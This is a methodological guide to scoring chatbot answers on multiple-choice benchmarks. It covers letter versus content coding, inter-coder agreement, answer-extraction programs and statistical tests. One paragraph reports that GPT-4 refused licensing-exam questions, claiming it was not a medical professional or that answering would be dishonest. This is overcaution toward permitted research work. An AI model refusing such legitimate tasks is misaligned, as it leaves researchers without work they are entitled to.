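Researchers who code by letter often make an exception for answers that state an option in words but give no letter, and may describe the exception in a sentence or less. In the study of eight chatbots on kinematics graphs, the exception applied to no more than 2.4% of responses for most of the chatbots, but to 9.0% for Claude 3 Opus. Opus scored 22.8% on the test, but could have scored as low as 13.8% without the exception. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 17.9%, and would still have scored at least 15.5%. The exception could therefore have determined which of the two scored higher.

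Jang, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors*, made the same exception on an exam with numbered options. They accepted the number of the correct option or, if the response contained no number, content that matched that option. They don't discuss conflicts between the number and the content. Read literally, their rule scores such responses by number, so this is coding by letter with content as the fallback.

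In a German study, *ChatGPT in medical school*, Friederichs, Friederichs and März (2023) looked for the option's wording instead of its letter. They entered 400 questions from a test that medical students take throughout their degree, and required the response to reproduce an option's exact wording. ChatGPT did so in 99.0% of its answers, but only 71.5% of those also gave the option's letter. A strict letter rule would have coded more than a quarter of the answers as N, on a test where ChatGPT scored 65.5%. Requiring exact wording leaves the coder very little to interpret. It suits typed options and a model that copies them, but it would count every paraphrase as wrong.

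Researchers agree more about how to score responses that give several answers. Odabashian, Bastin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of ChatGPT-3.5's Knowledge in Oncology*, scored them as wrong even if one of the answers was right, and gave no credit for answers outside the options. ChatGPT-3.5 gave two or more answers to 37 of the 1,040 questions. Accepting all 37 would have raised its score from 56.1% to 59.6% at most. Jang and colleagues also scored such responses as wrong, and *Performance of ChatGPT on the Chinese Postgraduate Examination for Clinical Medicine* did so if any of the answers was incorrect. Scoring them as wrong is the sensible choice for questions with one right answer, because otherwise a model could gain points by giving several.

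The studies differ most in how they treat unanswered items. Friederichs and colleagues dropped five responses that they couldn't interpret or that offered alternatives. Counting those as wrong would have lowered the score by less than a point. Exclusions made a far larger difference for Kung and colleagues, who coded answers as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate and reported accuracy with and without the indeterminate ones. On the first of the three licensing exams, in ordinary multiple-choice format, ChatGPT scored 55.8% without them and 36.1% with them, which implies that about 35% of the responses were indeterminate. The higher score measures how often ChatGPT was right when it gave a definite answer, rather than how many items it would get right in an exam.

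GPT-4 sometimes refused to answer because it was not a medical professional, or because answering test questions would be dishonest. Jang and colleagues discarded these refusals and asked the question again in a new session. This is reasonable in a study of medical knowledge, but it would be misleading in a test of a product, because users would get the refusals too. Any study should report how many questions it repeated.

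### Why N needs a reason

In the kinematics studies, the code N (not answered) covered different kinds of response. Polverini and Gregorcic (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, gave this code to 8% of ChatGPT-4's responses, nearly all of them on two of the 26 items. In some cases, the model had derived a solution that matched none of the options. When they repeated the test in April 2024, the figure was again 8%, but ChatGPT-4 now also asked for confirmation or further instructions instead of answering. Of the responses in which it used a plug-in to run its own computer code, two-thirds were coded N, partly because it made such requests so often.

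The share of N can also change while the score stays the same. Polverini and Gregorcic (2024), in *Performance of freely available vision-capable chatbots on the test of understanding graphs*, describe responses with no clear choice or several answers as rare, at 3.2%. Their later comparison of eight chatbots includes the three free ones from that paper, with identical scores, but reports a share of 8% to 15% for every chatbot. The coders probably used different criteria in the two papers to separate wrong answers from no answer. Both score as incorrect, so moving a response from one to the other doesn't affect the score, but it does affect any claim about how often a chatbot fails to answer.

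Four or five reasons are usually enough, such as "refused", "asked the user", "several answers", "fits no option" and "cut off". Their definitions should not overlap. For example, *How does ChatGPT-4 preform on non-English national medical licensing examination?* counts "no answer" as inaccurate but an answer without a definite choice as indeterminate, so two coders could easily disagree about how to classify a refusal.

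### Items with two identical options

Besides the "RACE TO RESCUE" question, *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* shows two more LVBench items that each have two identical options. One is about how a group of drummers plays. Options A and B both read "Play synchronously most of the time", but only A is scored as correct. The other is about the skills of a cartoon character, and its options B and D are identical, but only D is scored as correct. A model that recognised the right text every time and picked between the identical options at random would get the point half the time.

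When two options are identical, the coder should not apply the rule that two matching options mean N, because both letters stand for the same content. The content code can be "A/B", and the agreement code is valid if the stated letter is either of them. The letter column still records what the model wrote. A spreadsheet can find identical options before coding starts, so the coder doesn't have to spot them item by item.

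Accepting both letters as correct makes the item easier to guess. Someone who picks one of four letters at random has a 50% chance of being marked correct instead of 25%. If a test has many such items, dropping them is cleaner.

### Double coding and Cohen's kappa

In double coding, two people code the same responses without seeing each other's codes. The simplest measure of how well they agree is the percentage of responses to which they gave the same code. Some of that agreement would occur even if both coded at random, particularly when one code is much more common than the others. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

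κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that, when there are several codes, we find Pₑ by multiplying the two coders' shares for each code and adding up the results.

Suppose two people code 100 responses by content and give the same code to 85 of them. Their totals are:

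| | A | B | C | D | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Coder 2 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The agreement expected by chance is

Pₑ = 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.215

and so

κ = (0.85 − 0.215) / (1 − 0.215) = 0.81

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. These coders disagreed on 15% of the responses, about a fifth of the 78.5% expected if they had coded at random with the same totals. The totals also suggest a cause. The second coder used N twice as often as the first, so the two probably differ on how closely a description must fit an option.

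Researchers often call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons read X-rays and scans, uses these bands but notes that they are arbitrary.

Kappa should compare the options the coders recorded, including N, and not just whether each answer was right. When two coders follow different rules, one may read a response as A and the other as D, yet their scores will match if both options are wrong.

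High overall agreement can also hide poor agreement on the mismatches, which are usually a small share of the responses. If two coders each find 5 mismatches in 100 responses, but only 2 are the same ones, they disagree on 6 responses and agree on 94%. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, however, so kappa is only 0.37. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a more direct measure for rare categories, the *proportion of positive agreement*. It divides the number of cases that both coders found by the average number that each found, here 2 / 5, or 40%. Reporting it beside kappa is useful because kappa becomes unstable when nearly all the responses get the same code, as *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) points out for ratings of legal summaries.

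Coding by content needs double coding more than coding by letter does. The physicians in Kung and colleagues' study reached a kappa above 0.9 on multiple-choice answers, but only 0.74 to 0.81 when ChatGPT answered the same questions without seeing the options. These figures are only a rough guide, because the physicians were judging accuracy rather than matching descriptions to options. Still, the difficulty is similar, since both tasks require the coder to interpret free text.

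An evaluator who can't have every response coded twice can give the second coder a random sample, plus every response that the first coder marked as a mismatch or as N. The random sample is necessary because the first coder may have overlooked some mismatches. The evaluator should calculate kappa from the random sample alone, since the extra responses are harder than average and would lower it.

The coders should calculate kappa before they discuss disagreements, because afterwards they will agree on nearly everything. A third person can settle the disagreements that remain. This was necessary for 6.2% of the items in Kung and colleagues' study and 2.7% in the study of the Chinese licensing exam. If the same kind of response keeps causing disagreement, the instructions need another rule, and both coders have to recheck earlier responses of that kind.

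Double coding can't detect leniency that both coders share. If both see the answer key and count vague descriptions as correct, kappa will be high but the content score will be too high.

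## Scoring by program

A benchmark run can produce tens of thousands of responses, so a program usually extracts the answers and people check a few at most. Every such program has a rule for this, but its documentation seldom explains how the rule handles a response whose stated letter and content conflict.

### One response, five extractors

In the earlier question about the capital of France, option A is Berlin and option C, the correct answer, is Paris. A model might write "The answer is A. Paris".

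| Extractor | Result | Rule in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first letter | Any letter, whatever the model wrote | None of the three |
| Text patterns | A, wrong | Letter |
| Letter first, option text as fallback | A, wrong | Letter, or content if there is no letter |
| Language model that reads the response | A, C or N | Depends on its instructions and training |
| Model restates its answer | Probably A or C | None of the three, because this is a new answer |

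The first method uses only the probabilities of the four letters at the point where the answer should start, not the written sentence. A model that has learned the capital will probably give C the highest probability there, and will get the point even though its written answer has an A in it.

A text pattern such as "answer is" followed by a standalone capital letter finds the A in "The answer is A" but nothing in "The answer is Paris".

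Many programs therefore add a second step that searches for an option's wording when the first step finds no letter. If Paris is option C, "The answer is Paris" then yields C. When the letter and the wording conflict, the program uses the letter, because it skips the second step once it finds one. "The answer is A. Paris" still yields A.

A language model can follow any of the three rules if its instructions are clear enough. If the instructions don't mention conflicts, it will still resolve each one, but it may resolve similar ones differently.

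To get a restated answer, the evaluator shows the model the question and its own response, adds "Answer:", and takes the letter that comes next. The model may repeat the A or correct itself to C.

### First-letter probabilities

Taking the most probable letter as the model's answer worked reasonably well when models only continued a text, but a chatbot may start its reply with "Sure" instead of a letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared this method with the written answers of six open chat models. For Llama 2 7B, the two differed on 66.2% of survey questions about public issues, a figure often rounded to "over 60%". This is little evidence about knowledge tests, because Llama 2 7B refused about half of the survey questions, and a refusal can't match a letter unless refusing is one of the options.

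On MMLU, the two methods differed on 51.4% of questions for the same model and on 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B, the most consistent of the six. Llama 2 7B scored 34.9% by first letter and 41.0% by its written answers. The gap in accuracy is much smaller than the share of differing answers because on many of those questions both answers were wrong, and questions that only the first letter got right offset some that only the written answer got right.

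Text unrelated to the question also affected the probabilities. When the prompt contained a sample ending in "Answer: C", the first-letter method recorded C as Llama 2 70B's answer about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

Part of the problem is that the answer letter isn't always the first token. In *Look at the Text*, the follow-up study, Wang and colleagues found that Gemma 7B usually began by repeating "Answer:", which made its letter the third token. Reading the third token instead helped a little. Gemma's MMLU score was 30.2% when scored by first letter and 50.8% when scored by written answer.

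The problem persists in newer models. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three methods gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth, which looked for the letter at the start of the reply, gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. In a repeat on other models, the gap between this method and reading the written answer was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 points for Mistral 7B, so there is no standard correction.

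### Text patterns

Verma also tested extraction by itself. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 problems in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, and three programs then scored the same saved responses:

| Program takes | Score |
|---|---|
| The last number in the response | 90.37% |
| The number after the marker "####" | 87.87% |
| A number after "answer is", "final answer" or an equals sign | 54.59% |

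The third program often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Anyone who read a few dozen of its results would have noticed, so the 35.8-point spread mostly shows how much scores can vary when nobody checks the results. The two sensible programs differ by 2.5 points, or 33 problems. GSM8K has no answer options or letters, so none of these differences can come from a conflict between letter and content.

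Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, ran a similar comparison on MMLU. They used five reasoning models: Qwen3 in three sizes, and two 8-billion-parameter models that learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These are the five extraction rules they compared:

| Rule | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| strict-match | The text after "The answer is" or a close variant |
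| flexible-extract | A letter in brackets, such as (B), near the end |
| instructed-format | A letter in an "answer" field that the prompt asks for |
| answer-is-correct | "Answer is B", "B is the correct answer" and similar phrases |
| last-extract | The last capital from A to D that stands alone |

The ranking of the three Qwen3 models depended on the search pattern used to score their answers. Strict-match ranked the 8B model first, then 32B and 14B. Flexible-extract also ranked 8B first, but put 14B ahead of 32B. Answer-is-correct ranked 14B first, then 32B and 8B, and last-extract also ranked 14B first.

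One reason is that reasoning models often answer with an option's wording. Jo and colleagues show responses that end in "Merton" or "fornix", with no letter for a pattern to match. Other responses put the wording in a box, a habit from maths problems. In one such response from Qwen3-32B, strict-match found nothing, answer-is-correct took an answer from the middle of the reasoning, and last-extract returned C, a unit symbol in the option's text. Returning the wrong letter is worse than finding nothing, because it looks normal in the spreadsheet and nobody has a reason to check it.

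Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU-Pro ranged from 15.3% under strict-match to 72.1% with the patterns that come with the testing software. Some of the low scores were inevitable because the patterns that Jo and colleagues print for MMLU mostly accept only the letters A to D, and MMLU-Pro questions can have ten options.

The simplest pattern takes the first letter it finds. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) used it to score 13 models on up to 7,485 exam questions. The researchers told the models to reply with only the letter. Their program converted each response to capitals and took the first letter from A to E, and nobody corrected the results by hand.

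Taking the first option letter in a response suits a prompt that allows only a letter, but it can fail if the model explains itself. Converting the response to capitals adds another risk. Unless the pattern requires the letter to stand alone, "Die Antwort ist C" ("the answer is C") is read as D because of the first letter of "Die". Cirkel and colleagues report that they extracted a letter from every response, but that doesn't prove that every letter was the model's answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored 99.31% on the first exam and 98.37% on the second, so extraction errors can have lowered its scores by at most 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points.

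Programs that match option wording have a mixed record. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, found that simple matching beat small trained classifiers on three sets of questionnaire responses. In *My Answer is C*, string matching was right on only 55% of the survey responses, whereas a version of Mistral 7B trained on about 1,000 hand-labelled responses was right on 99%. Training on just 80 labelled responses gave 96%. The better choice probably depends on how closely the chatbots copy the options' wording, which is easy to check on a small sample.

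### Programs compared with human coders

Molfese and colleagues measured how well three kinds of answer extractor agree with people. Eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,700 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, under four prompts. The first prompt contained only the question and its options. The second also asked for reasoning followed by a line with "Answer:" and a letter, and the third asked for only that line. The fourth included five solved examples.

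The four annotators then labelled 1,000 of the responses, 250 for each prompt. Each person coded 400, of which 200 were common to all four. They found no valid answer in 58 responses, for these reasons:

| Prompt | Conflicting answers | Label binding | Refusal | Irrelevant | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reasoning first | 11 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Fixed format | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
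| Solved examples | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 23 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

"Conflicting answers" covers responses that argue for one option but conclude with another, or that endorse several. "Irrelevant" includes responses that name a nonexistent option or reject every option. Only the two label-binding errors pair a letter with another option's content. With so few cases, the true rate of these errors could plausibly be between about 0.02% and 0.7%.

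The next table gives each method's agreement with the human labels, as Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100. The last row shows how well the annotators agreed with each other.

| Method | Question only | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| First-letter probability | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
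| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another annotator | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The two xFinder extractors, which are themselves language models, did best overall, but they barely beat a set of 18 text patterns when the prompt fixed the answer format. When the chatbots reasoned before answering, every program did much worse than the human coders.

Averaging the paper's MMLU-Redux results over the eight models shows how easier extraction trades off against written reasoning:

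| Scored with | Reasoning first | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 57.6% | 57.7% |
| xFinder | 60.3% | 57.9% |

Reasoning raises these models' scores by 2.4 points when xFinder scores the answers, but an evaluator who used text patterns would have concluded that it doesn't help. The patterns lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score the most, by 6.1 points under the reasoning prompt, while three of the stronger models lost less than one point. Molfese and colleagues found that letting models write at length mattered most in science and maths and made little difference in the humanities.

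The solved examples gave the highest average, 60.7% with xFinder, and the programs scored those responses with little trouble. For small models like these, showing examples may be a better compromise than requiring a set format. The study tested models only up to 8 billion parameters and cut responses off at 512 tokens, so it doesn't show whether this is true for large reasoning models.

### Language models as extractors

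When xFinder and the annotators disagreed, xFinder had usually found an answer in a response that the annotators called invalid. Molfese and colleagues built a stress test around this weakness by having Gemini 1.5 Flash change only the stated answer in real responses, so that it contradicted the reasoning. One edited response gives the correct amount of toothpaste as "A. A smear", then explains that dentists recommend a pea-sized amount, which is option B.

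Such a response is invalid under the annotators' guidelines. The larger xFinder model flagged 1.9% of 1,000 such responses, and the smaller one flagged 0.6%. On another 1,000 responses, which argued for several answers at once, the larger model flagged 10.9% and the smaller one 0.9%.

These results are poor, but they don't measure how xFinder handles a mismatch between letter and content. Gemini's instructions were to replace the letter and the option's text together, so the two still match in "A. A smear". A scorer who goes by the stated final answer would code it as A under all three rules and would not fault xFinder. The test shows that these extractors don't compare the conclusion with the argument, so an evaluator who cares about that needs another tool. Nobody seems to have run the more relevant test, which would change the letter and leave the text alone.

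A language model used to extract answers may also answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder texts that listed all the options and added that one was clearly right, without saying which. The only correct output was "[No valid answer]". On MMLU-Redux, the larger xFinder chose an option in 58.9% of cases, and 68.2% of its choices matched the key. With four options, chance would give about 25%, so it was evidently using its own knowledge. The smaller xFinder chose an option for 96.9% of texts that only listed the options, but was right just 23.1% of the time, no better than guessing. The larger extractor is more harmful for scoring because its knowledge gives the tested model points it didn't earn.

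Evaluators now combine the methods, as in the 2026 comparison of chatbot websites with APIs. For most of its multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues (not the team that studied first-letter probabilities) used GPT-4o mini to extract a letter, and used text patterns when the model found none. Across all their benchmarks, they got a usable result for 99.9% of 102,048 responses.

GPT-4o mini was instructed to return an option's letter if the response stated that letter or gave the option's text, even in paraphrase. The instructions also covered refusals, ranked lists and letters the chatbot mentions while ruling options out. But if Paris is option C, the response "The answer is A. Paris" qualifies as both A and C, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them, though one more sentence would have been enough to provide one.

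The fallback patterns have a different flaw. As printed, the first one matches "answer", then a space or colon, then any letter, regardless of case, so in "the answer is B" it picks out the "i" of "is". The patterns were used so rarely that this can't have changed the results much.

One of the researchers checked the results by hand and agreed with the program on 98.7% of 1,280 items. Ten of the 17 disagreements were on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with up to nine valid answer letters. The check covered every multiple-choice answer that the program had scored as wrong or failed to extract in the lowest-scoring run for each model, benchmark and form of access, which is a sensible place to look for lost points.

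Any undeserved points would be among the responses marked correct, which the reviewer did not see. For example, if GPT-4o mini had read "The answer is A. Paris" as C, the response would have counted as correct. The 98.7% is therefore good evidence that the program rarely missed a right answer, but almost no evidence of how it treated mismatches between letter and content.

### Restating the answer

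Jo and colleagues propose to avoid patterns altogether by asking the model for its answer again. They switch its reasoning mode off, show it the question and its whole earlier response, add "Answer:", and take the most probable letter. On MMLU this beat the best of the five patterns for every model:

| Model | Best pattern | Restated | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 |
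| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 1.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 4.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 3.1 |

The three Qwen3 models now rank by size. Jo and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is more accurate, but an expected ranking is weak evidence that an extractor is accurate. They provide better evidence by hand-labelling 300 responses on which restating and pattern matching gave different answers. The restated answer matched the human label far more often.

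Restating usually recovers the model's original answer, but it can also change it, because the model sees the question and options again and may choose differently. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that some restated answers differ from the explicitly stated ones. For example, if a model wrote "The answer is A. Paris" when Paris was option C, it may now answer C. This corrects the mistake but removes the mismatch from the record. Because the method ends by comparing letter probabilities, a preference for certain letters can also affect the result.

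Restating also produces answers for responses that had none. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the responses had not finished reasoning when they reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. For Qwen3-14B the figure was 2.9%, and the best pattern already got about a third of those right, so completing the rest could add up to 1.9 points, more than the whole gain of 1.2. By the same calculation, unfinished responses could account for the entire gain for every other model except Qwen3-32B, where they explain at most 1.8 of the 5.0 points. These are upper limits, and the real shares are probably smaller, but a response that ran out of tokens arguably shouldn't get credit for an answer supplied afterwards.

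In a further experiment, other models restated the tested model's answers. R1-Llama-8B's responses scored 68.8% when it restated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them. A model that only copied out the stated answers could not raise the score much, so Qwen3-8B was probably solving some of the questions, though R1-Llama-8B may also have misread some of its own responses. Most of the differences between restating models were smaller, and Jo and colleagues recommend having the tested model restate its own answers.

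Restating is more a second prompt than an extraction rule, since it makes the model produce new text. Cirkel and colleagues treated it that way in a side test. They asked models without a reasoning mode to think step by step and then turn their own reasoning into one letter, and they reported this as a separate condition. An evaluator who asks for restated answers should keep the first response, code it too, and count how often the two differ.

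### Missed answers and real conflicts

When two extractors give different scores, it is usually because one of them missed the answer rather than because the model confused its letters. Molfese and colleagues' annotators found such label-binding errors in 0.2% of responses, while extractors using text patterns lost up to six points on the same models.

An evaluator can separate the two problems by running two extractors on every response and keeping both results. One looks only for a letter and the other only for an option's content.

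| Letter found | Content found | What it probably is |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A consistent answer |
| A | C | A conflict, or an error by one of the programs |
| A | None | A bare letter, or wording that the program missed |
| None | C | An answer in words, or a letter that the program missed |
| None | None | A refusal, an unfinished response, or two misses |

Only the second row can contain mismatches, and a person has to read those responses to confirm which ones are real. Many will be false alarms. For example, a model that writes "Berlin is in Germany. The answer is C" has mentioned option A's content only to rule it out. Searching for option content only in the sentence that gives the final answer removes most of these false alarms.

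A program with a fallback design checks a response's content only if it finds no stated letter. It therefore cannot detect responses in which the letter and the content conflict.

The last row needs a separate check because some responses hit the length limit before they were finished. Verma raised the limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K from 8 tokens to 1,024, and the model's score rose from 0.08% to 93.18%. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of the responses still hit the limit and the score was 51.55%. Most software records why a response ended, and evaluators should check that record before they rewrite any patterns.

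### Auditing an extractor

The obvious check is to compare the program's codes with a person's on a random sample, but high agreement can hide errors on the mismatches, as it can with two human coders. If 1% of responses are mismatches, a random sample of 200 will contain only about two.

The audit therefore needs extra responses from the places where mismatches and errors collect. After running the letter and content extractors, the evaluator can sort the responses into three groups and sample each one separately. The numbers in this example are invented:

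| Group | Responses | Checked by hand | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and content agree, or only one is present | 9,500 | 200 | 1 |
| Letter and content differ | 300 | 100 | 20 |
| Neither found | 200 | 100 | 30 |

The coder made 51 corrections in 400 responses, but 12.75% is far too high as an estimate for the whole run, because the sample is full of hard cases. Each group's error rate has to count in proportion to the group's size:

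0.95 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 20% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 1.7%

The single error in the first group contributes more than a quarter of that total. Large groups need a reasonably large sample even if they seem to have few errors, because finding no errors in 100 responses is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%.

The coder should work from the same written rule as the program and shouldn't see the key or the program's codes. Otherwise the audit partly measures how persuasive the program's answer looks. The sample has to include responses that the program scored as correct. It helps to count the errors that added a point separately from those that removed one, because a 2% error rate may leave the score unchanged if the two kinds are equally common, or shift it by two percentage points if all the errors go in the same direction.

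If real mismatches are too rare to test the program on, the evaluator can make some by taking 100 responses that state both a letter and an option's text and changing only the letter. A short script can do this. The right code for each altered response is known in advance: the new letter under coding by letter, the old option under coding by content, and N under the agreement rule. xFinder has not yet been tested this way. If a language-model extractor returns the new letter for 60 responses and the old option for 40, it isn't applying any rule, and its prompt needs a sentence about conflicts.

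Any fix to the prompt or the patterns needs testing on a fresh sample of responses. The program will do well on the responses that led to the fix, so its agreement on those no longer shows how it will handle the rest.

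## Computing and reporting the result

Once every response has a letter code and a content code, calculating the scores takes a minute. Working out how far to trust the difference between them takes longer. Suppose, in an invented example, that a chatbot answers 200 items once each and the responses fall into the four cells like this:

| | Right by content | Wrong by content |
|---|---|---|
| Right by letter | 120 | 6 |
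| Wrong by letter | 24 | 50 |

Score by letter = (120 + 6) / 200 = 63%

Score by content = (120 + 24) / 200 = 72%

Score under the agreement rule = 120 / 200 = 60%

Computing the mismatch rate requires one more count, because some of the 50 responses in the last cell may also be mismatches. If 10 are, the rate is (6 + 24 + 10) / 200 = 20%.

### McNemar's test

The nine-point difference is a fact about these 200 responses. A statistical test is useful for supporting a claim that this chatbot would also score higher by content on other, similar items.

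McNemar's test ignores the 170 responses that get the same verdict under both rules and uses only the other 30. Of these, 24 are right by content and 6 by letter. If neither rule had a systematic advantage, each of the 30 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Thirty tosses can come out in 2³⁰ ways, of which 768,212 have six heads or fewer:

768,212 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.0007

The two-sided test doubles this figure because an equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising. The exact p-value is about 0.001, so chance alone would rarely produce a split this uneven.

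The 63% and 72% scores come from the same 200 responses, so it is a mistake to compare them as if they came from two separate groups of 200. Doing so gives a p-value of about 0.05.

A small p-value doesn't show which rule is right, and the choice of rule can matter even when the p-value is large. If the 30 responses had split 15 to 15, the p-value would be 1, but switching rules would still change 30 verdicts. Testing the agreement score against the other two scores is pointless because it can never be higher than either.

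### Repeated runs of the same item

McNemar's test assumes that responses are independent, but a chatbot's repeated answers to the same item are not. On item 20 of the physics test, ChatGPT-4 was right by content and wrong by letter in all 60 runs. If those runs are treated as independent, the test gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, even though they all come from a single question with a confusing picture.

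Runs of the same item strongly resemble each other. ChatGPT-4o averaged 67% when scored by content. If each run independently had a 67% chance of being correct, the chance of an item being correct in all 30 runs would be about six in a million. Polverini and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4o answered 10 of the 31 items correctly in all 30 runs and scored 20% or less on six others.

The usual remedy is to resample whole items, a method called the *cluster bootstrap*:

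1. For each item, calculate the share of runs that are right by content and subtract the share that are right by letter.
2. Draw as many items as the test has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Each item brings all its runs with it.
3. Average the differences for the drawn items.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

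That range is a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the rule. In the example with 200 items, it runs from about 4 to 14 points.

The job-search company Indeed tested this method on simulated answers to 200 questions, from a model that was right 70% of the time. With five runs per question, the interval contained the true accuracy in 95.2% of 2,000 trials, close to the intended 95%. Also resampling the runs within each question made the intervals about 30% wider than necessary.

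Replacing the five runs with their most common answer produced an interval that missed the true figure in every trial. The accuracy of a majority vote can differ from that of a single run. If each of three runs has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 78% of the time.

How much do extra runs help? That depends on ρ, the share of the variation that comes from differences between items rather than between runs. Compared with a single run, *k* runs per item multiply the width of the interval by

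√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

In the simulation, ρ was only 0.025, and five runs cut the interval's width by more than half. In Indeed's tests on real questions, ρ ranged from about 0 to 0.89, and at 0.89 five runs cut the width by only about 5%. Misread layouts tend to produce the same wrong letter every time, which makes ρ high. At a ρ of 0.8, even 60 runs narrow the interval by only a tenth, so it is better to add more items than more runs.

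The standard errors of about one point in the physics study measure how much the scores would vary if someone ran the same 31 items again, so they are too small for a claim about other physics questions. The published item results give a lower limit for the uncertainty of such a claim. ChatGPT-4o's gain of 7.2 points is an average over items, one of which rose by about 96 points while 14 didn't change. Even if the other increases were all equal, the standard error of the average gain would be about 3 points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 1 to 13 points. The same calculation for ChatGPT-4's gain of 10.5 points gives a standard error of at least 3.6 and an interval of roughly 3 to 18.

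These intervals are rough because one extreme item strongly affects them. They are also a little too narrow, since ChatGPT answered the items in each screenshot together. Strictly speaking, an evaluator should resample the 22 screenshots instead of the 31 items.

### Items with a common layout

Suppose that 20 of the 200 invented items have lettered arrows as options. Splitting the results by layout could give this:

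| Items | Both right | Letter only | Content only | Neither | By letter | By content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with lettered arrows | 2 | 0 | 15 | 3 | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| 180 others | 118 | 6 | 9 | 47 | 68.9% | 70.6% |

The arrow items make up a tenth of the test but account for 7.5 of the nine points. On the other 180 items, 9 responses are correct only when scored by content and 6 only when scored by letter (McNemar's test, p = 0.61). Content scoring therefore has a large effect on one layout and no detectable effect elsewhere, and reporting only the nine-point gain would hide this. The difference would be less than two points on a test without arrow items and about 38 points on a test where half the items had arrows.

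Readers can't see this from the totals, so evaluators should publish results item by item. A file with one row per response is enough, if each row gives the item number, the run, the response text, both codes, the key and the layout type. The questions can stay secret. Polverini and colleagues share the responses but withhold the physics test so that it doesn't leak to students.

Item-level results also let evaluators use a statistical model that accounts for differences between items. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, did this with 22 models' answers to three benchmarks. According to NIST, this approach quantifies uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression, and it also estimates each item's difficulty.

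Evaluators should sort the items by layout before they look at the differences, because 200 items can be divided in so many ways that some group of 20 will almost always seem to explain the result.

### Does the ranking survive?

Add a second invented chatbot that answered the same 200 items:

| | By letter | By content | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 63% | 72% | 60% |
| Second chatbot | 66% | 69% | 65% |

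The second chatbot scores higher under the letter and agreement rules, but the first scores higher under the content rule. The simplest check is to make this table for every model and see where the ranking changes between rules.

A reader who has only one score and the mismatch rate for each model can sometimes rule out a change in the models' order. Switching rules can't move a model's score by more than its mismatch rate, so it can't reduce one model's lead over another by more than the sum of their mismatch rates. If both rates are 1%, a model that leads by three points stays ahead under any of the three rules. For ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o, the rates add up to 37.6%, far more than ChatGPT-4o's lead of 9.6 points by letter. ChatGPT-4o still led when the responses were scored by content, but nobody could have known that without recoding them.

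A change in ranking may also mean very little. One chatbot leads by letter and the other by content, each by three points, or six items. Suppose that under each rule the chatbots get different verdicts on 30 items, with the leader correct on 18 and the other on 12. McNemar's test, which can compare two models as well as two rules, then gives a p-value of 0.36 for each lead. Neither score shows convincingly that one chatbot is better, so the paper should call them level on both rather than report a reversal.

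With repeated runs, the evaluator can draw the same items for both models in every resample, so that both benefit equally from an easy draw, and count how often each model scores higher. Wang and colleagues used this method when comparing how consistently chatbots answered through websites and APIs.

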